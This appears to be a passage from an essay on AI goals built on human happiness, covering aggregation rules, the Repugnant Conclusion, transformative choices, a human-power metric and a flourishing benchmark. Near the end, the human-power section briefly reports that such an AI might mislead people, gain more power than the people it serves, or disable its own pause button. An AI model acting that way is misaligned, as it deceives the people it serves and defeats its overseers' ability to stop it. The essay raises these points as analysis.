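Happiness data are still useful even though people adapt to hardship. Satisfaction tends to be lower in poorer countries, and it often recovers only partly after people become unemployed or disabled. The data therefore show a lot of deprivation but probably understate it.

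Correcting for this is also risky, because someone has to decide that a person's life is worse than she says. Many disabled people object when others assume they can't really be satisfied with their lives. A fairer test is whether people still accept their situation when they know about a better alternative and could choose it. Nussbaum's villagers didn't, but many deaf people who could have surgery to improve their hearing decide against it.

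### Whose happiness, and over how long

Even someone who thinks only happiness matters has to tell the AI how to combine the happiness of different people. The table applies four such rules to five actions an AI could take for the five people described earlier, who rate their lives at 8, 8, 7, 7 and 2.

A rule that adds up happiness needs a neutral point, the rating at which being alive is neither good nor bad for a person. The rule subtracts the neutral point from each rating and adds up the results. Life satisfaction scales have no agreed neutral point, so the table uses both 0 and 5.

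| Action | Average | Total, neutral at 0 | Total, neutral at 5 | Average, with the dead counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6.4 | 32 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Raise the unhappy person from 2 to 4 | 6.8 | 34 | 9 | **6.8** |
| Let the unhappy person die | **7.5** | 30 | **10** | 6.0 |
| Add one person at 6 | 6.3 | 38 | 8 | 6.3 |
| Add ten people at 1 | 2.8 | **42** | −33 | 2.8 |

The AI helps the unhappy person only under Hibbard's rule about the dead, in the last column. If it maximises the ordinary average, it lets that person die, as Hibbard warned. It does the same if it maximises the total with a neutral point of 5, because a life at 2 then counts as worse than no life. If it maximises the total with a neutral point of 0, it adds ten people whose lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit called the extreme version of this the Repugnant Conclusion, in which a large enough population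 with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people.

Hibbard's rule would also give a machine that looks far enough ahead a reason to prevent even very happy people from being born, although he said that averaging avoids giving it a reason simply to increase or decrease the number of people. If someone who rates their life at 9 joins the group, the average rises to 6.8. When that person dies, the average falls to 5.3 and stays lower than it would have been if they had never joined. If the dead didn't count, the machine would instead have a reason to create people who were happier than average.

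Economists who use WELLBYs can avoid most of these problems because few policies have much effect on who is born or dies. A superintelligent AI might affect births and deaths everywhere through its influence on medicine and family life, so its designers would need an answer to these problems.

Adding up happiness can also be unfair when nobody is born or dies. An AI maximizing the total would lower one man's rating from 9 to 1 if that raised 1,000 other people's by 0.01 points each, because the total would rise by 2 points. It would also weigh the nurse's interests against everyone else's. If moving would raise her satisfaction by 0.5 points and lower her mother's by 0.7, the AI would try to keep her at home, even if she had asked it only for advice about her own career. Giving more weight to unhappy people would protect the man who falls to 1, but it could also require the nurse to give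 up far more for her mother.

The order of good and bad years also matters. Nozick compared a life that gets steadily happier with one that gets steadily less so, and thought most people would prefer the first even if it contained slightly less happiness overall. Suppose someone's happiness ratings over five years are either 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 or the same numbers in reverse, so that both lives total 30. If each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the improving life scores 23.7 and the declining one 25.4, so the AI chooses the declining one. Hibbard wanted distant years to count heavily, which would reduce this problem, but to favor improvement for its own sake, the AI would need a rule that considers the whole path.

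### Choices that change what a person values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed choices that people can't fully understand until they have made them. Her examples include becoming a parent and, hypothetically, becoming a vampire. People who have never had a child don't know what it will be like for them, and having one may also change what they care about.

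Perfect forecasts would solve part of this problem. An AI could tell the nurse how satisfied she would be as a parent, but she still wouldn't know what that life feels like. Critics of Paul point out that people can learn a lot from friends who have children, so the nurse may have some idea.

Forecasts of a person's happiness don't determine which of her values to judge by. Suppose a woman deciding whether to have a child cares most about her work and travel. By her present values, she would rate life with a child at 5. After having a child, she would care about different things and rate the same life at 8. She would rate life without a child at 7, both now and later. An AI that maximises her later satisfaction would recommend having a child, while one that follows her present values would recommend against it. They would disagree even though nobody has manipulated her and both her ratings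 of life with a child are honest.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to a person's values at different times. If *w* is the weight on the nurse's later values, life with a child scores 5 + 3*w*, which is more than 7 only when *w* is above two-thirds. The AI couldn't learn what *w* should be from more accurate forecasts. Paul suggests that the nurse ask herself whether she wants to discover who she would become. This leaves the decision to her, and an AI can't make it for her by comparing satisfaction scores.

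### What an AI could aim for instead

Each of the alternatives below avoids some of these problems, but each also needs something that happiness forecasts don't provide.

| Goal or use | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy informed preferences | Knowledge of what people would want if they understood their options | Deprived people may still want too little |
| Increase people's power to pursue their goals | A model of which goals each person could reach | More options may not improve anyone's life |
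| Support several parts of flourishing | A list of the parts and a way to settle conflicts between them | The authors of the list may impose their values |
| Give forecasts to people who decide | Time, information and real freedom to refuse | People may defer to a bad forecast or ignore a good one |

#### Informed preferences

An AI that satisfied informed preferences would not deceive someone who wanted real friends, even if the deception would make them happier. But it would put people in the experience machine if they understood it and still wanted to enter. Some philosophers think entering would be a mistake, while others think the choice should be theirs.

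The main difficulty is finding out what people would want if they were better informed. Heitzig and Potham (2025) point out in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that preferences change and that the same behaviour can fit different preferences. A nurse who stays in her job may love it or may be afraid of leaving. In his 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky went further and asked what humanity would want if people were wiser, knew more and had more time to think. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) don't assume in *Positive Alignment* that people's ideas of a good life would converge. If they didn't, the AI would still have to decide whose informed wishes to follow.

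#### Human power

Sen and Nussbaum responded to adapted preferences by looking at what people are able to do and be, such as living in good health or taking part in politics. Nussbaum lists ten such abilities. Heitzig and Potham propose a related goal that needs no list. Their AI tries to increase the number of different goals people could reach if they wanted to, without trying to learn what they want.

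To calculate a person's power, the AI squares the probability of reaching each possible goal, adds up the results and takes the logarithm to base 2:

power = log₂(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

If the nurse were certain to be able to reach either of two goals, the sum would be 2 and her power would be 1. If she had a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals, the sum would be 1 and her power would be 0. Squaring the probabilities therefore favours reliable choices over a long list of uncertain ones.

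The AI combines people's power in a way that protects those who have least. In simplified form, each person adds a penalty of 1 divided by their sum, in which each certain choice counts as 1. Reducing someone from two certain choices to one raises their penalty from 0.5 to 1. Giving more power to another person who already has two certain choices can't make up for this, because that person's penalty can only fall by less than 0.5. The AI also avoids offering so many options that people start to make mistakes.

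Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated one person from the place they wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The experiment demonstrates the idea well, but in a setting far simpler than a city full of people with conflicting goals.

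The proposal handles deprivation well, because a clinic would increase the villagers' power even if they had never thought of asking for one. But the measure counts every possible goal equally, so a city with a hundred interesting careers could give the nurse more power than her home town, even if all she wants is to see her mother every week. Heitzig and Potham also say that their AI might mislead people about how others will behave, gain more power than the people it serves, or disable its own pause button if it thought it was helping enough. They leave open how to deal with changes in population.

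#### Several parts of flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to support human flourishing while remaining safe. They identify four families of theories about what makes a life go well: pleasure and satisfaction, getting what one wants, a list of things that are good in themselves, and developing virtues such as courage and wisdom. They recommend drawing on all four.

This is more realistic than a single happiness score, but the AI still needs a way to decide what to do when the parts conflict. The nurse may find her work on the cancer ward both stressful and deeply meaningful. The theories conflict too. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a common objection to lists of goods is that they imply something can improve a person's life even if it leaves them "utterly cold". Laukkonen and colleagues recognize that a system built on a fixed idea of the good life could become paternalistic,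 so they want users and communities to choose what it promotes. That is sensible, but people who have learned to expect little may choose too modest a goal.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark shows how much a measure of flourishing depends on who chooses what it includes. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) used 1,229 questions to score 28 language models on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The best model scored 72 out of 100. The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean (the seventh root of their product), so strength in one area makes up for less of a serious weakness in another than it would in an ordinary average. A model with six scores of 80 and one of 20 gets about 66 instead of 71.

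Six of the seven dimensions come from research by Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, who treated religious community as one route to flourishing rather than a separate part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture. They had good reason to think that faith matters to many people, but a model can now lose points for doing poorly on something that an atheist doesn't consider part of a good life. Other language models also grade the open-ended answers. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model's answers fit this account of flourishing, not whether its users' lives improve.

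An AI whose only goal was happiness would also favour some cultures over others. *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study suggesting that the wish to maximise personal happiness is largely confined to rich Western countries. If so, an AI that maximised happiness everywhere would pursue a goal that many of the people it served had not chosen.

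#### Forecasts for people to use

An AI adviser can be useful even if no one has settled what makes a life go well. Suppose it forecasts that a nurse's satisfaction will be 7.4 if she moves and 6.9 if she stays. She can still stay because she promised to look after her mother, without converting that promise into satisfaction points. An agency that uses forecasts only as a warning sign doesn't need a complete theory of wellbeing either, because it can ask people what has gone wrong.

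This works only if people can refuse the advice without punishment and somebody has the authority to act on a warning. It will also leave some people less happy than a perfect maximiser would, because people make mistakes and institutions act slowly. An agency that relied on warnings alone could still miss severe deprivation. Satisfaction in Nussbaum's villages might have held steady for years while the women had no clean water, so the agency would also have to check the water supply.
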